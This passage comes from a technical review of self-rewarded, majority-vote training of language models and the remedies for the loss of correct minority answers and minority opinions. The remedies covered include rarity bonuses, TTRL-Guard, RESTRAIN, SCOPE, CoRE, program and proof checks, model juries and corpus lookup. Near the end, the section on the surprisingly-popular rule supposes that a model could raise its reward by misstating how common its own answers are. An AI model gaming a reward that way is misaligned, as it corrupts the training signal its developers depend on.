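In English, all 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range the models covered. The rest were for answers more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. When the researchers drew four answers from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. People can't choose a view that never appears among their options, even if many of them hold it.

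This is also the best evidence here that a model's most frequent answer can differ from the one most people prefer. A majority-vote reward applied to such requests would probably make the secular, self-expressive answers more common and move the models further from what most people in the survey prefer.

Combining people into one reward does a different kind of harm, because it discards information about who prefers what. In the analysis by Slocum and colleagues, the scores still reflect how evenly people split. A 60–40 split produces a gap of 0.41 between two scores, and a 99–1 split produces a gap of 4.6. Strong optimisation then distorts these proportions. With $\beta$ at 1 the tuned model would preserve the 60–40 split, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would favour the majority's answer 98% of the time.

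Some disagreement is only noise, though. Raters disagree with one another 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, and much of this is probably random error. Slocum and colleagues point out that favouring the majority can then help, as a majority vote among raters would. But the same setting that removes careless ratings also removes sincere minority views, and nobody can tell the two apart from the numbers alone.

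Little of the evidence on narrowing comes from training on real human preferences. The Olmo 3 models learned largely from text generated by other models, and GPT models judged some of the comparisons. Dierking and colleagues constructed their labels. Skobelev and colleagues used people's own answers, but they trained models to imitate those answers and didn't use them as a reward. The formula for preference tuning applies directly to human preferences, but it describes an ideal optimum. The case that averaging human preferences erases minority views therefore rests more on mathematics than on experiments that isolate the effect.

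### Remedies for opinions

The KL penalty does two jobs at once. It keeps the model's answers plausible by the standards of the starting model, and it keeps them varied. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each job its own weight. With $\alpha$ as the weight on variety (entropy) and $\beta$ as the weight on plausibility, the optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p(y)^{1/\alpha}$$

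Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and leaving $\beta$ at 0.1 would restore the 55, 20, 15 and 10% shares in the example. On chat prompts from HH-RLHF, the method balanced quality and variety better than raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures.

Quality still fell at the highest settings, and the researchers found the method worked best between ordinary tuning and full proportionality. In the example, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 would still leave the minimum wage with 99.2% of the answers, and raising it to 0.4 would leave 88%. A setting that noticeably improves overall variety could therefore do little for a small minority. The main tests measured how much the answers differed from each other in meaning, content and logic, but did not compare the answers with the views of a population.

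The same device would work less well with a vote, because a vote contains no information about people. For the same four views, with $\alpha$ at 1 and almost no weight on the starting model, the majority-vote reward would lead to 48% of answers giving the leading view and about 17% giving each of the others. Every view would remain, but education and lower taxes would be equally common, although twice as many people prefer education.

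In the distribution-matching method of Dierking and colleagues, a developer explicitly sets how often each stance should appear, and training penalizes the model when its answers depart from that mix. The ideal result is a compromise between the target and what the reward alone would produce. If the reward alone would give one side 99% and the target is 60%, weighting the two equally brings that side down to 92%, and giving the target a weight of 0.9 brings it down to 70%. The penalty changes only how often each stance appears, so better-rated answers keep their advantage within a stance.

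The method has had only preliminary tests so far, in two settings with a Llama model. In both, training strengthened one rewarded value and moved the mix of stances on a different value closer to its target. The practical version compares the target with answers pooled across many prompts, which requires less sampling. But a model could then meet a 60–40 target by always taking one side on six questions out of ten and always taking the other side on the remaining four, so anyone who asked a particular question would always get the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural in practice because they care about how often each view appears across all the prompts that raise the issue. The method also relies on a language model to judge stances, and someone still has to choose the target.

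Giving people more varied answers to compare addresses the problem at an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. The model evidently could express these values but seldom did by default.

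To test whether this helps training, the researchers tried to teach two Llama models each of four values, using prompts from PRISM. With separately drawn options, the fine-tuned models expressed the desired value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the options came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied options, they did so roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the test shows that varied options make values learnable, but doesn't show that a model tuned on real people's choices would represent them fairly.

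Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of them are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can measure how much they disagree. But tuning on the dataset with one combined reward and a small $\beta$ would still favour the majority.

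Varied responses would not fix a frequency-based self-reward. When a model deliberately writes four different responses, each view may appear once, so counting views no longer shows which one the model favours, let alone which one people prefer. Writing varied responses works because a person, or a judge standing in for one, chooses among them.

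## Remedies that protect rare answers within the vote

Several research groups have tried to protect minority answers without people, answer keys or a second model. They count the model's own samples differently or change how strongly each count affects training. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues say such safeguards reduce a model's tendency to reinforce its own errors, but note that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

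### How large a bonus for rare answers must be

The simplest protection is an extra reward for answers that few samples give. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large this reward must be. They use "exploration" to mean anything in the reward or training objective that keeps a model's answers spread out. Like the lock-in theory, their analysis covers one question at a time and gives each answer its own score.

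The strength of exploration determines which outcomes are stable. One answer always ends up dominating when exploration is below a lower boundary, and the answers always stay spread out when it is above an upper one. Between the two, the outcome depends on the leading answer's initial share.

The boundaries are simplest for the agreement reward when training also pulls the model towards giving all $n$ possible answers equally often. They are $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, or 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the other nine are equally likely, a pull of strength 0.18 is enough to stop it from dominating. Once the leading answer reaches 50%, the required strength is 0.28, so a weaker pull is enough if it is applied early in training. With a majority-vote reward and 16 samples, the boundaries rise to 0.36 and 0.77, so a strength that works for the agreement reward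 can be too weak for the majority-vote reward.

A bonus for rare answers adds the following to each sample's reward:

$$-c\,\log\left(\frac{N_a}{G}\right)$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of samples that give the same answer, $G$ is the total number of samples, $c$ is the strength of the bonus, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose all samples but one agree. Each agreeing sample receives 1 from the vote and almost no bonus, while the dissenting sample receives only a bonus of $c\log G$. The dissenting sample receives a higher total reward only if $c$ is greater than $1/\log(G-1)$, which is 0.37 for 16 samples and 0.24 for 64.

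The bonus must be larger if training adds it after GRPO has divided the advantages by the standard deviation. When the samples nearly agree, that division magnifies small differences. A bonus inside the reward grows along with the vote, so the threshold stays the same, but a bonus added afterwards does not grow. With 15 of 16 samples agreeing, the gap that the vote creates between the majority samples and the remaining one rises from 1 to 4.1, so a bonus added afterwards must be 4.1 times as large. Two to three times the original threshold is enough while a model's answers are still spread out. The table gives the thresholds for questions with free-form answers.

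| Samples per question | Bonus added before the division | Added after, answers still spread out | Added after, one answer dominating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

GRPO's scaling weakens a KL penalty for the same reason. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the model collapses but doesn't prevent the collapse.

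Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, selected so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. With eight samples per vote, the predicted threshold was 0.51, and they set the bonus strength to 0.6. After 200 steps of plain majority-vote training, one answer held at least 95% of the samples on 66–79% of the problems where no answer had done so at the start. This figure was about the same (62–77%) when they added the bonus after the division, but below 2% when they added it before. In further runs, the actual thresholds were between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after it, close to the predictions.

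| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% |

The bonus reduced the fall in pass@32 from about 25 points to about 11, but it removed nearly all of the gain in single-sample accuracy. The trade-off might be better on other problems. On the selected problems, plain majority-vote training didn't increase the number of questions with a correct leading answer, so voting was less useful than usual.

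### Why a bonus cannot change the winner

Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes their order of likelihood. For a less likely answer to overtake a more likely one, the two would first have to become equally likely, but then both would receive the same update and stay equal. The same argument works backwards in time, so answers that start unequal never become equal. Such exploration can therefore keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the most likely one.

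The proof covers the average update on a single question. A lucky vote or updates from other questions can still reverse the order. In a multiple-choice experiment by the same researchers, some questions switched to a different leading letter after they had collapsed, which the single-question theory doesn't allow.

The bonus also does not preserve a correct minority answer's lead over wrong answers. The bridge example has seven samples for 1889, five for 1887, two for 1878, and one each for 1901 and 1910. A bonus of strength 0.4 lowers the advantage of each 1887 sample from −0.88 to −1.34, while the single samples for 1901 and 1910 get +0.37 because the bonus is highest for the rarest answers.

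If the votes were large enough for 1889 to win every time, the model would settle at about 75% for 1889 and 6% for each of the other four years. The right year would still appear in roughly two thirds of sets of 16 samples, so a later check could find it. But its probability would have fallen from 31% to 6%, and the counts would no longer show that it had been the strongest alternative.

### Acting while the vote is still contested

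Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard for early training, when correct answers that later disappear can still win votes. It tracks each question's flip rate, the share of the last five training steps in which the winning answer changed.

TTRL-Guard's first part gives a question less weight in training while its flip rate is high. It also slightly reduces the weight of questions on which one answer has dominated from the start. This weight multiplies the question's whole contribution to the update. As Mehrish and Vascon point out, GRPO's division would cancel a weight that multiplied only the rewards.

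Its second part gives a small reward to strong runners-up. An answer qualifies if it has at least a quarter of the samples and the flip rate is above 0.3. In the bridge example, 1887 has enough samples, but it would earn the reward only if the winner had changed at least twice in the last five steps. A correct answer that always comes second gets no reward, and neither does one with a tenth of the samples. Wrong runners-up can also qualify, and accuracy fell when the researchers gave this part more weight.

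The last part reduces training on questions where one answer appears to have locked in. If a question was once contested and its leading answer now averages more than half the samples, training skips it 70% of the time. This limits further damage but doesn't restore the lost answer.

The table compares TTRL-Guard with plain majority voting. Accuracy is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. "Degraded" problems are those the model initially answered correctly at least half the time, but on which its accuracy then fell by more than 20 points.

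| Model | Accuracy, plain vote | Accuracy, TTRL-Guard | Degraded on MATH-500, plain vote | Degraded on MATH-500, TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 29.2% | 53.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 45.5% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% | 0.8% | not given |

TTRL-Guard seems mainly to protect answers that were already common, and few rare correct answers became common under it. Problems whose correct answer starts with less than 15% of the samples and never reaches half fall into the "always wrong" class. On MATH-500, that class shrank only from 36.4% to 35.2% of problems for the Llama model, and it grew from 20.2% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

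The method needs no extra samples. It made each training step 3.8% slower for the Llama model and 29.3% faster for Qwen2.5-7B, where skipping questions saved more time. Lin and colleagues say it works best when a model starts with 30–70% accuracy and that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. Tuning them for accuracy would require some known answers, but the method is meant to work without any.

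### Giving every answer some weight

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats each distinct answer in turn as correct instead of choosing a single winner. It computes the GRPO update for each case and combines the updates, giving more weight to frequent answers. If the weights are proportional to the counts, the advantages in the bridge example are +0.21 for 1889, almost zero for 1887, −0.30 for 1878 and −0.42 for each of the two answers that appear once. The right year, 1887, is no longer penalized, but the wrong year, 1889, is still reinforced. The rule uses only counts, so the proof about order applies to it too.

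RESTRAIN also penalises all samples equally when the most frequent answer appears in fewer than three of the 16 samples. It gives less weight to questions on which the original model's samples disagreed. Setting these weights takes one extra round of sampling before training.

Yu and colleagues trained two models on about 14,000 mathematics problems without answers and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems and two of science questions. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 38.0% before training, 42.2% after plain majority voting, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with gold rewards. RESTRAIN fell further short of gold rewards on OctoThinker-8B, which averaged 30.6% with plain voting, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with gold rewards.

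Replacing the weighted answers with a single majority answer made training collapse and left Qwen3-4B-Base at 37.5%. Giving every distinct answer the same weight made training collapse even sooner. Frequency evidently contains useful information about these problems, so a remedy that ignores it can do more harm than majority voting.

Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher on the two science tests, MMLU-STEM and GPQA-Diamond, when trained with RESTRAIN than with gold rewards. These tests require factual knowledge as well as reasoning, but the training votes were all on mathematics, so the results don't show what happens when a model votes on facts. Some of the gains may also be due to answer format, since OctoThinker-8B scored 8.6% on MMLU-STEM before training, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

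RESTRAIN's penalty for low agreement would help little with the most worrying errors about rare facts. If a famous wrong name appears in 45% of the samples and the right one in 30%, agreement is high enough that the penalty almost never applies. The penalty seems sensible when errors are scattered. In the earlier example, where the right answer has 12% of the samples, more than half of draws of 16 have no answer that appears three times, so RESTRAIN would penalise every answer equally instead of rewarding whichever happened to lead.

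### Weighing votes by confidence and similarity

A method needs information beyond the vote counts to deliberately favour a correct minority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the model's certainty. It gives each sample a bonus of (1 − the answer's share of the samples) × (1 − a measure of uncertainty), so a rare answer gets a large bonus only if the model seems sure of it.

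Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each response's vote by the model's confidence. Their method, SCOPE, splits each response into steps and scores how strongly the model favoured a few next tokens over the alternatives within each step. The response's weight is the average of these scores. In the bridge example, 1887 would win if the average weight of its five samples were more than 1.4 times that of the seven for 1889.

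SCOPE then divides the samples into subgroups and holds a separate vote for each, using answers drawn at random from the full set. A close runner-up can win some of these votes, so its samples sometimes earn a reward. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size to balance agreement against the variety of winners.

Across four models, SCOPE's average accuracy on mathematics was 1.8 to 4.4 points higher than plain voting's, with about 10% more computation, though Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.3 points on MATH-500. In a check with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the share of votes that picked the right answer during training rose from 25% to 31%, so most still picked a wrong one. When Lin and colleagues ran SCOPE themselves, it beat plain voting by 5.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B and 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B, but did no better on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B, it also slightly outperformed TTRL-Guard (29.6% against 29.2%).

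Mehrish and Vascon's method, CoRE, compares every pair of samples that give the same answer. It counts a pair as stronger support if the two chains of reasoning use similar wording and the model was confident in both. It then repeatedly shifts weight towards the best-supported group. Each sample starts with the same weight, so a larger group still begins with an advantage.

Without confidence, $n$ correct samples can outvote a larger group of $m$ wrong ones only if their similarity score is more than $(m-1)/(n-1)$ times as high. For eight samples against 24, that ratio is 3.3. CoRE's settings keep the scores between 0.55 and 1, so similarity alone cannot reach it. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured between right and wrong samples, the required ratio falls to just under 1, but it rises if the wrong samples are more confident.

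Across 42 combinations of seven models and six sets of questions, with three runs of each, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Most of the improvement came from training with any kind of vote, and CoRE's more elaborate rule added 1.3 points. The difference ranged from 7.5 points in CoRE's favour to 4.6 points against it. CoRE uses the same samples as plain voting and adds very little computation. In three comparisons, it reached plain voting's final accuracy in 54–70% fewer training steps.

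GPQA-Diamond was the only one of the six sets outside mathematics, and here the models did train on votes about science questions. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 29.2% with plain voting, 30.4% with CoRE and 31.5% with a simpler vote weighted only by confidence, compared with 25% for guessing. The evidence for adding similarity comes from harder mathematics problems, where CoRE beat the confidence-weighted vote in 13 of 14 comparisons.

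Confidence may be a worse guide to rare facts. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that it fails when a model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers, which could easily happen when a famous name displaces an obscure one. Short factual answers also contain little reasoning to compare. No one appears to have tested any of these methods on facts ranked by popularity, so their value for long-tail knowledge is unknown. Confidence is even harder to justify as a guide to opinions, because a view that the model states confidently need not be more widely held or better supported.

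### Which recommender remedies carry over

Recommender systems often correct for popularity by weighting each click by the inverse of exposure. If a system shows a film to only 2% of users, each click on that film counts 50 times. This works because the system measures exposure separately from choice. A film that 10 of its 20 viewers liked can rank above one that 100 of its 1,000 viewers liked.

This correction fails for a self-rewarded model because the same samples supply both the exposure and the votes. Dividing an answer's votes by its share of the samples gives every answer the same score, so the corrected vote is always a tie. In the bridge example, seven divided by 7/16 and five divided by 5/16 both equal 16. The version of RESTRAIN that gave every distinct answer equal weight was similar to this correction, and it collapsed sooner than the plain vote.

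Re-ranking changes a recommender's final list without changing its predictions, for example by reserving places for less popular items. A language model could do something similar by showing the user its two or three most frequent answers instead of training on the vote. That would preserve every minority answer, but the model would have to draw many samples for each question and would gain nothing from training. TTRL-Guard's small reward for runners-up is the nearest equivalent during training.

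Exploration carries over best from recommender systems, but it loses part of its value. A recommender sometimes shows items it would not normally choose, because users' reactions reveal whether they like them. A bonus for rare answers similarly keeps the model producing unusual answers, but the model gets no feedback showing which of them are right.

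## Remedies that check the vote against outside evidence

Programs and formal proofs provide the strongest evidence for overturning a wrong majority, but they work mainly in mathematics. Checks on rare facts rely mainly on other models and reference sources, and both tend to be weakest for the rarest facts.

### Running a program on each solution

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, add a check to TTRL. A language model called the verifier turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, which should recompute the answer from the problem itself. A sample passes if the program's output matches the sample's answer. Each sample that passes counts as five votes and each of the others as one, and training rewards every sample that matches the winning answer.

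The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second column gives the share of questions on which a vote among 16 samples picked a wrong answer before training.

| Test | Vote wrong | Check changed the winner | Accuracy after plain voting | Accuracy after checked voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35% | 12.9% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 51% | 10.8% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 81% | 5.4% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

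Wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, but the check changed fewer winners on the harder tests, so it must have left most wrong majorities on AIME 2024 in place. Without any training, the check raised the accuracy of the 16-sample vote on that test only from 19.2% to 20.8%. Small corrections may add up over many training steps, since checked voting beat plain voting for all five models on all three tests.

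The verifier's mistakes help explain why it changed so few winners. Across three models, correct solutions passed 41–59% of the time, and only 25–39% of the solutions that passed were correct. These figures imply that wrong solutions passed about a fifth of the time. A correct sample was therefore worth about 3 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.8. If all wrong answers pass equally often, a correct minority answer wins on average when it has more than 60% as many samples as the leading wrong answer, for example five against seven but not two against seven.

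Running the programs accounted for about half of the gain on AIME 2024. The verifier's judgement alone raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the programs raised it further to 20.8%. A very small verifier made results worse because it often copied the proposed answer into the program instead of computing it.

Checking made training take 26% longer with 64 samples per question. But checked voting with 16 samples reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 in less than half the time plain voting with 64 samples took to reach 15.8%.

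The clearest success was on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Plain voting lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while voting checked by a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. The solver works because these puzzles contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas no program can compute when a bridge opened from the question alone.

### Requiring a proof

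Chen and colleagues' method, JURY-RL, applies a stricter test. After a vote among the samples, a program tries to prove the winning answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, samples with the winning answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Only the winning answer needs a proof, so a batch of 128 questions with eight samples each requires 128 attempts instead of up to 1,024.

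A failed attempt doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the program may have mistranslated the problem or missed a valid proof. JURY-RL then uses a fallback called ResZero, which gives the leading answer a tiny penalty and compares the remaining samples with one another, rewarding answers that are common among them. If 16 samples for a mathematics problem split as in the bridge example, the advantages would be as follows.

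| Samples with the answer | Majority-vote reward | ResZero, no proof found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | +1.13 | −0.03 |
| 5 | −0.88 | +1.20 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −1.06 |
| 1 (two such answers) | −0.88 | −1.81 |

ResZero strongly favours the runner-up, which helps if the runner-up is right. But the fallback still depends on answer frequency. A correct answer sampled only once gets the largest penalty, and if the most common answer was correct but unproved, training reinforces a wrong runner-up.

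On the training problems, the proof system approved 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the wrong approvals, about one in six, to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean. A language model acting as judge approved 96.1% of correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it approved were correct.

The table gives average scores over nine tests, including some on code and general knowledge. The last two columns replace ResZero with simpler fallbacks.

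| Model | Plain vote | JURY-RL | Gold reward | No proof: no reward | No proof: reward the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 43.2 | 34.2 |

The scores in the last column are up to seven points lower than those for plain voting, although the two methods should be the same. If the fallback rewards the leading answer, samples with that answer earn 1 whether or not a proof exists. Either the two versions differed in some other way, or separate training runs can vary by several points. JURY-RL's lead over plain voting is at most 2.8 points, so it could partly be chance, although it appears with all three models. JURY-RL also beat gold rewards on pass@k in mathematics by 1.6 to 4.1 points, which suggests that it preserved more correct answers that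 repeated sampling could find.

### Training a corrector on known answers

In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the proof with a language model that they train to correct the vote. They train it on questions with known answers, kept separate from the unlabelled questions used later. They give extra weight to cases where the leading answer is wrong or a minority answer is right.

The corrector then stays fixed while the main model trains. It gives a solution with the most common answer a score from 0 to 9 and accepts the answer if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it scores the second most common one. If it accepts neither, no sample earns a reward.

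In the paper's example, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 give the right one, and 4 give other wrong answers. A majority vote gives each correct sample an advantage of −1.13. If the corrector rejects the most common answer and accepts the second most common, each correct sample gets +1.48 instead.

TRUER was more accurate than plain voting in all nine combinations of model, test and corrector. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B with a corrector of 4 billion parameters.

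| Test | Measure | Plain vote | TRUER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | Samples given the right reward | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| AMC 2023 | Single-sample accuracy | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| AMC 2023 | pass@32 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Samples given the right reward | 61.4% | 88.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Single-sample accuracy | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| AIME 2024 | pass@32 | 46.7% | 43.3% |

Pass@32, the better sign of whether correct minority answers survive, rose in seven of the nine combinations and fell slightly in the other two. A correct answer that ranks third in the vote still gets no reward. The method also needs labels, and Shen and colleagues set aside 130 of the 500 MATH-500 questions to develop the corrector.

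A corrector would probably help less with rare facts. Training on labelled questions might improve its recall, as gold rewards do, but mainly for facts it has already stored. *T1*, a 2026 paper on verification, found that small models struggled with checks that depend on memorised knowledge, including fact-checking, even after learning from larger verifiers. For obscure subjects, a corrector would therefore need to be a larger model or be able to consult a reference source.

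### Asking other models

Models from different developers make different mistakes, so a vote among them can expose an error that one model repeats. *LLMs as a Jury* measured how strongly errors coincide, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (always on the same questions). The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. When other models chose among 12 solutions by a Qwen model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. On the science questions of GPQA, it rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance.

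The paper also used such votes for training. A student model answered each of 6,000 GSM8K questions eight times, and the researcher fine-tuned it on the solutions that matched a chosen target. The table gives the change in MATH-500 accuracy in percentage points.

| Solutions kept if they matched | 1.5-billion-parameter student | 7-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
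| The majority of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| The correct answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

For the smaller student, voting by other models produced most of the gain that correct answers did. But its lead over self-agreement was only three points (15 questions) in a single run of each version, and it disappeared with the larger student. All three voting models were larger than the smaller student, so they may have helped because they were stronger rather than because their errors differed. The experiment also used fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

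*Co-RL* applies the idea to reinforcement learning by training two models at once. Each earns rewards for matching the other's majority answer, so neither model's votes determine its own reward. Across seven text benchmarks, this raised scores by 3.0–7.9 points on average, which was 0.8–2.0 points more than the strongest label-free alternatives. TTRL eventually collapsed in the paper's long runs, while Co-RL stayed stable. The main extra requirement is training a second model.

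Exchanging votes weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. If both models most often give the same wrong answer, each rewards the other for it. If their most common answers differ, the model with the less decisive vote should tend to change first, because it receives a more consistent signal than it sends. The correct answer prevails only if the better-informed model also has the more decisive vote. The experiments support choosing models from different families, since models from the same family soon agreed on nearly everything.

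### When models share their errors

Voting across models cannot detect an error that all of them make. *LLMs as a Jury* estimates how often this happens with

$$\text{Shared-error rate} = s^M\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right]$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the same popular wrong answer as the others. The average covers questions of varying difficulty. Suppose four models each have a 60% chance of being wrong on every question in a set. If $s$ is 0.3, they will all agree on a wrong answer about 0.1% of the time. If a famous name attracts wrong answers so strongly that $s$ is 0.9, they will do so 8.5% of the time.

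Four models almost never agreed on a wrong answer to competition math problems. They did on six of the 198 GPQA questions, but two of these were grading mistakes. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption, such as reporting energy per mole when the official answer was per gram. The rate of agreement on wrong answers was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, partly because the test is multiple-choice.

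None of these tests ranks facts by popularity. Models trained on similar web text could all learn a wrong date that many pages have copied, or favour the better-known of two names. The earlier evidence is mixed. Qwen and Llama rarely repeated each other's consistent errors, but models tended to share their errors about Colombian law.

Voting by other models also creates a risk for rare facts that self-voting avoids. Suppose one model gives the correct year of a bridge's opening in 80% of its samples, while the other models share a wrong year. A self-vote would reinforce the correct year, but a vote by the other models would train it away. *LLMs as a Jury* acknowledges that a panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members' abilities differ greatly. For an obscure fact, only one member may have learned the answer.

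### Answers more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a rule that lets an informed minority win. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many people will give each answer. The rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is more common than people predicted.

Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60 of 100 people say yes and predict on average that 80% will agree. The other 40 say no, but they expect the mistake to be common and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is then

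$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 76\%$$

Only 60% say "yes". The other 40% say "no", more than the predicted 24%, so the rule chooses "no". The rule works when people who know the truth also know about the common mistake, and people who make the mistake underestimate how many others disagree.

This method suits cases where a famous name displaces an obscure one. A panel of different models could follow the same procedure with one extra prediction per answer, but the better-informed models would have to predict the others' mistake.

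The rule is harder to apply to a single model, because all its runs use the same parameters. If the model predicts its own answer frequencies accurately, no answer is more common than predicted, so the rule can't select one. It could help only if runs that reach the right answer make different predictions from runs that reach the wrong one. With many possible answers, a one-off error that no run predicted would also count as surprisingly popular, so the rule would have to require a minimum share of runs. If the rule were used as a training reward, a model could also increase its reward by underestimating how common its own answers are.

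### Looking facts up

The most direct way to check a rare fact is to look it up in a written source. *Beyond Math and Code* uses a search index to count the places in Wikipedia that mention a sentence's subject and object close together. A sentence loses 0.2 for no matches and 0.1 for one to four, gains nothing for five to 19, and gains 0.1 for 20 or more.

Averaged over six models, this training raised accuracy on PopQA for subjects at every level of popularity.

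| Popularity of the subject | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 7.0 points |
| Second quarter | 5.2 points |
| Third quarter | 7.6 points |
| Most popular quarter | 12.3 points |

Both this corpus reward and the separate reward for correct final answers contributed. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, PopQA accuracy rose from 18.5% before training to 20.1% with the answer reward but no corpus reward, 21.1% with the corpus reward but no answer reward, and 26.3% with both. The 21.1% result is the most relevant to training without an answer key, and it suggests a real but modest benefit. It doesn't show whether accuracy improved on obscure subjects.

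Counting matches in Wikipedia also favors popular answers, as voting among the model's samples does. The method ignores the relation between subject and object, so a sentence that wrongly says a composer was born in Vienna scores as well as one that correctly says the composer died there. A wrong answer can score higher than the right one if it names something more famous. A fact that Wikipedia states clearly but only once will usually lose points, even though one clear statement would satisfy a human fact-checker.

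Reading the relevant passage avoids some of these problems, but it takes longer and evidently doesn't guarantee better results. FSPO, an earlier method, uses a language model to judge whether written evidence supports each sentence, and it also rewards correct answers. *Beyond Math and Code* reports that FSPO raised PopQA accuracy by 0.4 to 4.8 points across four models, compared with 4.4 to 7.7 points for the match counts. In a timing test with two of the models, FSPO took about ten hours on one graphics processor, while the counts took under two. The developers of the counting method ran the comparison, so it may favour their approach.

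KnowRL, another method in the comparison, rewards a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain. It lowered PopQA accuracy for all four models, although some of the refusals may have been sensible.

No reference source covers the whole long tail. Wikipedia has relatively little on local law, many areas of regional history, or subjects documented mainly in little-used languages. Penalizing answers that have no match in the source treats these gaps as evidence of error.

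Neither rewarding nor penalizing an answer would be safer when the source has nothing relevant, as TRUER does when its corrector accepts neither answer. A vote could then propose an answer and a passage search could check it, in place of JURY-RL's proof. This would stop a wrong vote from directly suppressing an undocumented fact, but it wouldn't help the model recall that fact, and updates from other questions could still change the answer. The benefit of retrieval therefore depends on rare facts that the model gets wrong but that someone has recorded in a searchable source.

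### Opinions have no equivalent check

No program, proof or encyclopedia can establish whether a kingdom should become a republic. A vote across models wouldn't provide independent evidence either. A panel of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, for example, would reinforce their shared preference for secular values and self-expression. The surprisingly popular rule wouldn't help either, since it is designed to find a correct answer, and an opinion isn't more likely to be right because it is unexpectedly common.

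Surveys can show how many people hold each view, which the model's own samples cannot. Survey results could serve as the target for the distribution-matching method of Dierking and colleagues, but a developer would need a good survey for each topic and population.
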